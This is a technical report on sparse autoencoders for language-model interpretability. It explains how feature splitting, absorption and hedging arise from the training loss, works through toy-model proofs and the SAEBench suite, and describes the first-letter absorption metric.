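# Benchmarking absorption and splitting in sparse autoencoders across architectures and dictionary widths

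## Sparse autoencoders and three ways their latents go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers train SAEs to find out which concepts a model represents while it processes text. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a language model carries a long vector, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. A single coordinate of that vector rarely corresponds to a recognizable concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents many more concepts than the vector has coordinates by using a separate direction for each concept, with slight overlap between directions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. SAEs are trained to recover these directions without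 labels.

A *feature* is a concept that the language model represents, such as "this word starts with S". A *latent* is one hidden unit of the SAE, and ideally it captures one feature. Many papers use "feature" for both, which is harmless when each latent matches one feature. The distinction matters here because splitting, absorption and hedging are all mismatches between features and latents.

### What an SAE computes

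Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries. The encoder turns it into a vector $f$ of $m$ latent activations, with $m$ larger than $d$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s are matrices, the $b$s are bias vectors, and $\sigma$ is an activation function that sets most entries of $f$ to zero. (Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent to changing $b_{\text{enc}}$.) Each latent has two parts. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ determine when it fires. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly it fires. In a well-behaved latent both parts correspond to the same feature, but in many of the latents discussed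 below they do not.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, over many activations, a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the SAE for using its latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The third is optional and is usually added to revive dead latents, which are units that no longer activate on any input. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no countermeasures.

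Two numbers describe a trained SAE. *Dictionary width* is $m$, the number of latents; 16k and 65k are common, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million on GPT-4 activations. Width includes dead latents, so it can overstate how many latents the SAE uses. *L0* is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

### Five activation rules

SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. In a comparison, the practical difference is whether the experimenter can set L0 directly or only push it towards a target.

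The oldest design uses the ReLU function, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, with an L1 penalty, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$. Some papers call it the L1 SAE and others the ReLU SAE. Raising $\lambda$ lowers L0, but the size of the effect has to be found by trial and error. The L1 penalty penalises the size of an activation as well as its presence, which biases every activation downwards. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this *shrinkage* with a single feature of magnitude 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 1/2$, so the SAE outputs half the true value even though it could reconstruct the feature perfectly. An SAE could also avoid the penalty by scaling its encoder down and its decoder up, which is why trainers commonly hold the decoder columns to unit length.

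Their remedy, the Gated SAE, separates the decision to fire from the estimate of how strongly:

$$f = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x))$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gate}}$ and $\pi_{\text{mag}}$ are two linear functions of $x$, each with its own bias, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\pi_{\text{gate}}$, which avoids most of the shrinkage in the magnitudes, but L0 still depends on $\lambda$.

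A JumpReLU SAE gets a similar separation from a threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with a separate learned $\theta$ for each latent. With a plain ReLU, the only way to silence weak false alarms is to lower the encoder bias, and that drags down the correct activations too; a threshold removes the false alarms and leaves the rest untouched. (A Gated SAE whose two functions share their directions turns out to compute exactly a JumpReLU, so the two designs differ in how they are trained more than in what they can express.) The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents itself. A count gives no usable gradient for the threshold, so training substitutes an approximate one for inputs that land close to it. Even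 so, $\lambda$ is a price per active latent and not a quota, and the L0 that comes out is whatever the price produces.

For each token, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals $k$ and the loss needs no sparsity term. However, a token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this constraint by keeping the $n \times k$ largest values across a whole batch of $n$ tokens. The average is still $k$, but in their experiments some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the selection across the batch, so that one input's activations do not depend on the other inputs in the batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The threshold is an average over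 training batches, so L0 on new text should be close to $k$ but not exactly $k$.

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs set L0 directly, while ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs control it only through a penalty coefficient. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for every architecture they trained, but they warn that the penalty-based ones may miss those targets.

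### Probes as a reference

Researchers need an independent way to locate a feature before they can say that a latent has missed it. They use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier (usually logistic regression) trained on the model's activations with human-supplied labels. The probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$ and classifies the feature as present if the sum exceeds a threshold. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the *probe direction*, and the overlap between that direction and a latent's decoder column shows how much of the feature the latent carries.

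Spelling is a convenient test because the labels are unambiguous. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained one probe per letter to recognise the first letter of a token. Each probe finds a direction that separates the labelled examples. The model may not use exactly that direction, though the match seems good for first letters.

A *k-sparse probe* is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are only $k$ of the SAE's latents. Building one involves choosing the latents and then fitting the classifier on them. To choose the latents, Chanin and colleagues first fit an L1-penalised classifier on all of them and keep the $k$ with the largest weights. For their general probing test, Karvonen and colleagues instead compare each latent's average activation on positive and negative examples. With $k = 1$, the result is the one latent that best detects the feature.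 The latents that a k-sparse probe identifies as carrying a feature are the feature's *main latents*.

The F1 score is a common measure of such a detector's quality. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the detector fires) and recall (how often the detector fires when the feature is present). Recall matters more than precision here.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

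*Feature splitting* occurs when a concept that one latent represents in a narrow SAE is divided among several recognisable latents in a wider one. For example, "math" splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. In a 16k-wide SAE at layer 0, two latents align with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on uppercase L. This split seems harmless, since both latents are easy to find and name, and together they cover the concept. Someone studying capitalisation might even prefer having two latents.

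*Feature absorption* is superficially similar. It requires a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without the parent. For example, "the word short" is a child of "starts with S". In a different Gemma Scope SAE (layer 3, width 16k, L0 of 59), latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on " short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead, and its decoder direction includes a component of "starts with S". This component is small, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the probe direction, but latent 1085 fires so strongly that it supplies about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

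The model depends on that component. When Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the letter S on this word dropped far more than when they removed any other latent. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test, the effect nearly vanished. The child's latent has therefore absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's own latent fails to fire on this word. Training favors this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two.

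Chanin and colleagues call absorption a problematic variant of splitting, and the border between the two is blurry. For example, "starts with S" could be described as having split into latents 6510 and 1085. This is a bad description because nobody looking for S-words would think to include a latent for "short", and there may be dozens of other words like it. Any benchmark has to draw a line between legitimate parts of a split and absorbers, and its scores depend on where that line is.

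Users can't detect absorption by the usual method of interpreting a latent. People generally name a latent by reading passages on which it fires, and those passages don't show where it should have fired but didn't. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that catches 95% of the relevant tokens and misses an arbitrary 5%. The missed tokens are ordinary words, and the latent misses the same ones every time. A 5% miss rate might be tolerable if the misses were random or limited to borderline cases that a user could anticipate. Absorption is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect biased or deceptive behaviour. It is also a problem for anyone tracing a circuit (the chain of components behind some behaviour), because the latent they are following drops out on some inputs and an unrelated-looking one takes its place. It doesn't affect someone who only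 needs the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, since latent 1085 still contributes the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, but they only tested for it with first letters. It seems reasonable to expect absorption beyond spelling too, because the mechanism requires only a parent concept and a child concept, and such pairs are everywhere (mammal and pig, Asia and India, colour and red). But we can't infer from this how much absorption to expect for a given concept.

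*Feature hedging* occurs when an SAE has too few latents and only one of two correlated features gets its own (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). Suppose the SAE has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". Ideally, the S latent would contain none of the "short" direction. But "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is, so the SAE can lower its average reconstruction error by mixing a little of the "short" direction into the S latent. The latent then adds a trace of "short" to the reconstruction of every S-word, including "sugar" and "seven". The two features need not be a strict parent and child, as any correlation can be enough. If they are negatively correlated, the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature.

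Applied to the same pair of features, the possibilities look like this:

| Case | Latent | Fires on | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user would want | 1 | every word that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| | 2 | "short" | "short" |
| Absorption | 1 | words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| | 2 | "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |
| Hedging | 1 | words that start with S, and "short" more strongly | "starts with S" plus some of "short" |

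In the absorption rows, the first latent's decoder direction is uncontaminated, but the latent fires incorrectly. Hedging contaminates both the encoder and the decoder. As the dictionary widens, hedging decreases while absorption tends to get worse, so changing the width to reduce one may well worsen the other.

### SAEBench

Most published comparisons of these failures across designs use SAEBench, a public suite of eight evaluations that Karvonen and colleagues released with more than 200 SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard. The SAEs have widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, and are for one middle layer each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They cover the five activation rules above, a variant of the penalty called p-annealing, and the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct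 the input without using later groups.

Absorption is one of the eight evaluations. It also counts splits, because it identifies which latents share each first-letter feature. The other seven cover reconstruction quality, how well a language model can describe what a latent responds to, k-sparse probing, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and three tests of whether intervening on one concept leaves others unaffected. Chanin treats absorption, unlike most of the others, as a diagnostic for one specific failure rather than a measure of overall quality. This seems right, since an SAE could score well on absorption and be poor in other ways.

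None of SAEBench's original eight evaluations measures hedging, and there is no sign that the maintainers have added such a score since. PyPI's *SAE Bench* page for version 0.6.0 still gives the total as eight but lists nine evaluations. The ninth is a second version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin mentions another diagnostic, for "meta structure", that the page omits, so neither list is quite complete, but neither includes hedging. Hedging may be missing because SAEBench tests a finished SAE as it is, whereas the measure that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso propose requires adding new latents to the SAE and training it further.

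## Why training produces absorption, splitting and hedging

Absorption, splitting and hedging all lower the training loss, but they act on different terms of it. Examples with a few known features are enough to show which term each one affects. The same examples suggest how each failure should change with L0 or dictionary width, and we can check a benchmark against these predictions.

### A toy model with four features

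In the standard demonstration of absorption, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features, each represented by one of four orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature is either absent or present with magnitude 1, and an input is the sum of the vectors for the features present. The first feature is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE on 100 million of these inputs, using four latents, a ReLU and a small L1 penalty.

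When the four features occur independently, the SAE recovers them perfectly. Each feature gets one latent, whose encoder and decoder both point along the feature.

Chanin and colleagues then made one of the 5% features, the child, occur only together with the 25% feature, the parent. The child's overall frequency stayed the same, so it was present in a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The two features outside the hierarchy still got perfect latents. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component along the child, so it did not activate when the child was present. The child's latent now added the parent and the child together. As a detector of the parent, the parent's latent would have perfect precision and 80% recall.

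The run that works and the run that fails differ only in how the features co-occur. Both have as many latents as features, directions that don't overlap, and practically unlimited training data, which rules out several other explanations for the failure.

### The proof, and how far it reaches

To see why the loss favours this outcome, call the parent's direction $u$ and the child's $v$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of two-latent SAEs without biases, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

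$$\text{encoder rows: } u - \delta v \ \text{ and } \ v, \qquad \text{decoder columns: } u \ \text{ and } \ v + \delta u$$

As $\delta$ rises, the parent's latent responds less to inputs that contain the child, and the child's latent contributes more of the parent's direction. With the toy model's frequencies, three kinds of input can occur:

| Input | Probability | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction |
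|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | $p_{00} = 0.75$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | $p_{10} = 0.20$ | 1 | 0 | $u$ |
| $u + v$ | $p_{11} = 0.05$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)u + (v + \delta u) = u + v$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$, so the first term of the loss has no influence on it. The expected L1 penalty is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

which falls steadily from $2p_{11} + p_{10} = 0.30$ at $\delta = 0$ to $p_{11} + p_{10} = 0.25$ at $\delta = 1$. Any positive penalty coefficient therefore favours full absorption.

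This version of the proof slightly overstates the saving from absorption because it lets the child's decoder column grow. At $\delta = 1$ that column is $u + v$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, whereas people training SAEs commonly fix decoder columns at length 1. Under that rule, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction. At full absorption the expected penalty is then $0.05\sqrt{2} + 0.20$, or about 0.27. The saving shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.03, but the penalty still falls continuously as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Some SAEs leave the decoder free and multiply each activation's penalty by the length of its decoder column. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that this has the same optimal solutions as fixing the length, up to rescaling, so the smaller saving applies there too.

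A more serious limitation is that the proof compares only SAEs within one family. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, point out that it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. For this pair of features taken alone, a short argument fills the gap. With decoder columns of length 1, the activations that reconstruct a vector exactly must sum to at least the vector's length. The vector $u$ has length 1 and $u + v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, so no exact reconstruction can have an expected penalty below $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2}$, however many latents it uses. Full absorption reaches that floor. (This assumes a decoder bias of zero, which is the best value when three quarters of the inputs are zero.)

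Dorrell derives a more general result without assuming anything about how the data arose. It gives a condition that any two latents must meet for an L1-penalised dictionary to be even locally optimal. The condition uses the second latent's activation, rescaled by subtracting its mean and then dividing by that mean, so that zero activation becomes $-1$. On inputs where the first latent is inactive, the range of this rescaled activation must include $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder columns.

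Suppose the "dog" latent (the parent) and the "labrador" latent (the child) each track their feature faithfully. The labrador latent is then inactive whenever the dog latent is, so the range is the single point $-1$. This forces $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two columns must be identical, and the pair is unstable at any other angle. An absorbed pair satisfies the condition because its latents never fire together and each can fire while the other is inactive.

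Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. He found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but he did find violations on French, German and code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a grammatical latent for "as/like" did. A hierarchy that training has removed on one kind of text can evidently reappear on another, so a benchmark's choice of text may affect how much absorption it finds.

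The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it describes an ideal dictionary, whereas a real encoder may be unable to compute the best activations. It also applies only to the L1 penalty. Other sparsity rules create a similar pressure because one active latent can replace two, and Chanin and colleagues report absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE.

### Is training just getting stuck?

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe absorption as a place where training can get stuck, whereas the account so far treats it as the solution with the lower loss. In their example, a "dog" latent responds to three breeds while a separate latent responds only to border collies. They prove that if a latent can respond to all the breeds together, an encoder that leaves one breed out is also possible. They connect such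 patterns to *partial minima*, points where adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss.

The two accounts differ on whether better optimisation would reduce absorption. It should if training gets stuck at a suboptimal solution, but if absorption is the optimum, better optimisation should leave it in place or make it more complete. The second account seems right for the hierarchy in the toy model, because full absorption reaches the lowest possible penalty at zero error. Tang and colleagues analyse a loss with no sparsity penalty, and their approximation to it counts only inputs with a single active feature. It therefore omits the inputs where parent and child occur together, which are the only ones where absorption reduces the penalty. They also show that reviving dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B, but they did not measure absorption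 in that experiment.

*C²R* (2026) traces the cause to sparsity objectives that treat each sample separately, which is compatible with the proof. The penalty is a sum over inputs, and each input's term depends only on the activations for that input. The loss gives a latent no extra reward for firing on "short" if it also fires on "sugar" and "seven".

### Partial absorption

Full absorption works cleanly in the toy model because the parent and child always occur in the same proportion. A latent has a single decoder column, so it can only add them in a fixed ratio. Chanin and colleagues tested what happens when the ratio varies by giving the parent's magnitude a variance of 0.1. The trained SAE responded like this:

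| Parent's magnitude | Child's magnitude | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The child's latent supplies most of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference. If the child's decoder column has length 1, these numbers imply that the child's latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent each time. That is below the parent's typical magnitude, which makes sense because latents can add to a reconstruction but can't subtract from it, so the parent's latent can correct a shortfall but not an excess. On a typical input containing both features, the two activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for a faithful pair.

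A test that detects only silent latents would count the last row as absorption but not the two above it, even though the same mechanism produces all three.

A second variation fixed all magnitudes at 1 but made the hierarchy imperfect, with the child occurring alongside the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when both were present. The child's latent contained about a third of the parent's direction, so on inputs with only the child, it fired at 0.95 and added roughly 0.3 of the absent parent. This reconstruction error limits how far absorption can go. Absorption therefore doesn't need a strict hierarchy, and it seems to weaken gradually as the relationship loosens.

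### Hedging from the same numbers

Now take the same parent and child but give the SAE only one latent. Suppose it fires with strength 1 whenever the parent is present, and ask which decoder column $d$ minimises the squared error

$$0.20\,\lVert u - d \rVert^2 + 0.05\,\lVert u + v - d \rVert^2$$

The answer is the average of the inputs on which the latent fires. A fifth of them contain the child, so $d = u + 0.2v$. A column that contained only the parent would reconstruct $u$ perfectly and miss $v$ entirely on 5% of inputs, for an expected error of 0.05. The mixture makes a small error on every input with the parent and a smaller one than before on inputs with the child:

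$$0.20 \times 0.2^2 + 0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04$$

Squaring the error is what makes the trade worthwhile, because it penalises one large miss more than many small ones.

A real latent can also fire more strongly when the child is present. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and there are no biases, the best direction contains about 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent, and the error falls slightly further, to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment with these frequencies, and the trained latent aligned about a quarter as strongly with the child as with the parent, in both encoder and decoder.

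The sparsity penalty has almost no effect here. The latent already fires whenever the child is present, because the parent is present too, so mixing in the child doesn't make it fire on any additional input. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by calculating the loss for a single latent as its direction turned from the parent towards the child, both with no L1 penalty and with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. The loss was lowest at the same mixture in both cases.

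The following table puts the one-latent and two-latent solutions side by side, with decoder columns of length 1:

| Solution | Latents | Expected squared error | Expected L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Parent with 0.2 of the child (hedging) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.255 |
| Faithful parent and child | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Full absorption | 2 | 0 | 0.27 |

With one latent, hedging gives lower reconstruction error but a slightly higher L1. When a second latent is available, the solutions reconstruct equally well, and absorption has the lower L1. Adding the missing latent therefore removes the hedging and creates the conditions for absorption.

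When features are correlated but don't form a hierarchy, a stronger sparsity penalty can stop a latent from mixing them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with one latent on two features, where the second occurred on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it. The latent mixed the two features at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but learned only the first at 0.1. Mixing increases the sparsity penalty here because the latent also fires on inputs that contain only the second feature. When they reversed the two percentages, the latent picked up a negative component of the second feature, which a stronger penalty did not remove. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in either case.

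The decoder bias can hedge too. With one latent for two independent features, the latent learned one feature without mixing in the other, but the bias contained 0.2 of the other feature, which matched how often that feature occurred. The bias is added to every reconstruction, so it acts like the latent of a parent feature that is always present, with every other feature as its child.

Dorrell reaches the same conclusion by analyzing what an optimal dictionary can leave out. A feature missing from the dictionary can remain in the reconstruction error if it varies enough while the existing latents are inactive. A missing "labrador" feature can't remain there because it never occurs without "dog", so its direction ends up in the dog latent even when the two directions are orthogonal.

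Whether a mixed latent counts as an error depends on what the SAE is supposed to recover. Shi and colleagues note that a language model may itself merge correlated features, in which case a mixed latent could describe the model correctly. The mixture is clearly wrong in the toy examples, where the true features are known, but judging it in a language model requires separate evidence about how the model represents those features.

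### Why extra latents encourage splitting

Splitting improves sparsity in much the same way as absorption, but it needs spare latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that a single latent for "red triangle" can match the reconstruction of separate latents for "red" and "triangle" at a lower L0.

This can happen even when the two features are independent. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "red" and one for "triangle", then gains a third. The third latent can learn to fire only when both features are present, by adding the two directions in its encoder and using a negative bias to cancel the response to either one alone. Each original latent acquires a negative component along the other feature, so neither fires on a red triangle. The reconstruction is still exact, but one latent is active instead of two, and the L1 penalty for a red triangle falls from 2 to about 1.41. The clean recovery of independent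 features in the four-feature model probably depended on the SAE having no spare latents.

Dorrell takes this argument to its limit. Whenever two latents with different decoder columns fire on the same input, a new latent pointing at that input could replace them with less total activation. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore assign one to every data point. Data points on the same ray from the decoder bias can share a latent, because its activation can vary in strength, and points very close to the bias need none. When he trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data, only four became active, one for each arm. Language-model activations don't fall along so few rays, so there is little reason to expect splitting to stop at any practical width.

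Makelov and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, showed that the finer latents don't have to correspond to anything in the data. Their data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so it had only two features, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalty strengths. Makelov and colleagues also examined GPT-2 small on a task where one binary property was the position of a name in the sentence. The SAE spread this property over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. By contrast, splitting "starts with L" into upper and lower case gives two latents that a person can name. The loss rewards both kinds of split, so the number of splits in a wide SAE is weak evidence about how finely the model divides a concept.

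### The HiPACE phase boundary

The δ proof shows the direction of the pressure but gives no threshold, because in a strict hierarchy any positive penalty is enough. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for a different situation, in which several children of one parent are present at once. It also calls the outcome absorption, but it means that the children collapse into a shared parent direction and lose their own latents. This is nearly the opposite of absorption as the rest of this report uses the term, where the child's latent survives and the parent's latent fails to fire.

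In their model, each child is the parent direction $u$ plus a residual direction of its own, scaled by $\alpha$. The residuals are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. An input with $k$ active children is the sum of those children, so it contains $k$ copies of $u$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of encoding the input:

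- One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent, firing with strength $k$, misses all the residuals and costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$.

The parent latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. With more active children it falls towards 0.25, because one parent latent replaces more child latents. With only one active child there is no threshold, because using the parent latent adds error without reducing the number of active latents. In the first-letter task, the token " short" contains only one child of "starts with S", so the threshold does not apply to the case that absorption benchmarks usually test.

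In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the transition came within about 5% of the formula's prediction for all 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. But these simulations calculated the loss of each encoding directly and compared the two, so they mostly verify the algebra. Training TopK SAEs on the artificial data is a harder test, and the transition came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, and the SAEs had learned a parent latent alongside latents for some of the residuals, a mixture the formula doesn't cover.

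The evidence from a language model is weaker. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction for an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, using 50 families of nouns from WordNet. They expected a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower between each family's estimated threshold and how consistently its members activated the same latent, but found $+0.41$. They traced this largely to family size, which affected both quantities, and then developed a different statistic that compares how well the SAE's decoder columns match the parent and the children. On held-out families, it gave correlations of $-0.605$ at layer 6 and $-0.914$ at layer 11, in the predicted direction. Testing on held-out families was sensible, and groups of unrelated nouns didn't reproduce the result. However, they chose the statistic after the first test failed, and chose a different version for each layer. They also controlled for family size,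 which leaves the estimated threshold depending mainly on how far the children spread around the parent. The correlation could therefore reflect the geometry of the model's activations as much as any effect of SAE training.

One of their checks fails to rule out hedging. They argue that hedging can't explain their results because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents are closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging alters the encoder and decoder in the same way, as the one-latent example shows, so a hedged latent's directions should also be closely aligned.

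### What to expect from sparsity and width

Absorption should increase as L0 falls. In a strict hierarchy with fixed magnitudes, the strength of the sparsity penalty makes no difference, but few pairs of features in a language model are likely to meet those conditions. When magnitudes vary or the child sometimes occurs alone, absorption adds some reconstruction error, and with a stronger penalty it can add more error and still lower the total loss. Absorption also reduces the penalty in proportion to how often the parent and child occur together, so it should be most likely with common children, other things being equal.

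Absorption should also increase with dictionary width, because a child needs its own latent before it can absorb anything. An SAE with no latent for "short" can't lose "short" from its "starts with S" latent through absorption. Each word-specific latent that a wider SAE adds can stop a more general latent from firing on that word. Chanin and colleagues found higher absorption rates in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope SAEs. Splitting should also increase with width and sparsity, since it depends on spare latents and on a reward for using fewer latents at a time.

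Hedging should decrease with width, as more features get their own latents. Its relationship with L0 is harder to predict. In the toy examples, a stronger sparsity penalty has no effect on hedging for a strict hierarchy or a negative correlation, and reduces it for a loose positive correlation. HiPACE suggests the opposite effect, in which a high penalty per latent pushes several related features into one latent. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which SAEs with too low an L0 mixed correlated features. The rule that sparsity causes absorption and reconstruction causes hedging is accurate for the two-feature examples, but it may be too simple for an SAE that has to represent thousands of features with few active latents.

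These arguments predict the direction of each effect but not its size. They also imply that a low absorption score can result from hedging. In the toy model, the single hedged latent fires on every input that contains the parent, while the absorbed latent misses a fifth of them. A benchmark that counts missed cases would therefore give the one-latent SAE a better score, even though that SAE has no latent for the child and mixes part of the child into the parent latent.

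## Measuring absorption with the first-letter task

To count the cases that a latent misses, a benchmark needs a label for whether the feature is present in each input. Chanin and colleagues used the first-letter task, which provides such a label for every token in the vocabulary.

Spelling is also useful because its hierarchy is strict and each letter has many possible children, since SAEs often have latents for single words. Gemma-2-2B can also do the task. When Chanin and colleagues gave it ten solved examples in the prompt, it reliably named the first letter of tokens of any length, although its accuracy at spelling whole tokens fell as they got longer.

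The test has four steps:

1. Keep only the vocabulary tokens that consist of English letters, with or without a leading space. Use 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Place each token in a prompt that asks for its first letter, after a few solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". Record the residual stream at the token's position and train 26 probes on these activations, one for each letter.
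3. Find the main latents for each letter with k-sparse probes. A letter can have more than one main latent if an extra one raises the F1 score enough.
4. On the test tokens, look for cases where the probe recognises the letter but the main latents don't account for it. Then check whether other latents have taken over.

The 2024 absorption rate and the SAEBench absorption score differ mainly in the fourth step. Both count each vocabulary token once, however often it occurs in real text. Missing a very common word therefore counts no more than missing an obscure fragment, and neither measure gives the share of real text on which a latent would fail.

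### The "short" case in numbers

The example of " short" shows what the fourth step has to detect. Write $p$ for the unit probe direction, $f_i$ for the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ for its decoder column, scaled to length 1. The latent's contribution to the feature is then

$$c_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

A latent can make a large contribution by pointing closely along $p$ or by firing very strongly. The "short" latent, 1085, makes a large contribution because it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, 6510. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's.

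To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues measured how strongly it preferred the correct letter:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's logit for letter $l$, the raw score before conversion to a probability, and $y$ is the correct letter. They inserted the SAE into the model and added its reconstruction error back, so the output stays the same until someone alters a latent. Then they ablated one latent at a time, setting it to zero, and recorded how far $m$ fell.

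Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while the effect of ablating any other latent was well below 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a fall of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400.

The effect came from the latent's small S component. When they removed that component by replacing the decoder column $d$ with $d - (d \cdot p)\,p$, the effect nearly vanished.

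### The 2024 absorption rate

The absorption rate applies the same reasoning to every letter. A test token counts as absorbed if it meets all of these conditions:

- The probe classifies its first letter correctly.
- None of the letter's main latents fires.
- The latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.
- That latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

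The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-tokens, the main latents are inactive on 150 of them, and 60 of those meet the last two conditions. The main latents miss 15% of the tokens, and the absorption rate is 6%. The other 90 misses may have another cause, or they may be absorption that the conditions don't cover.

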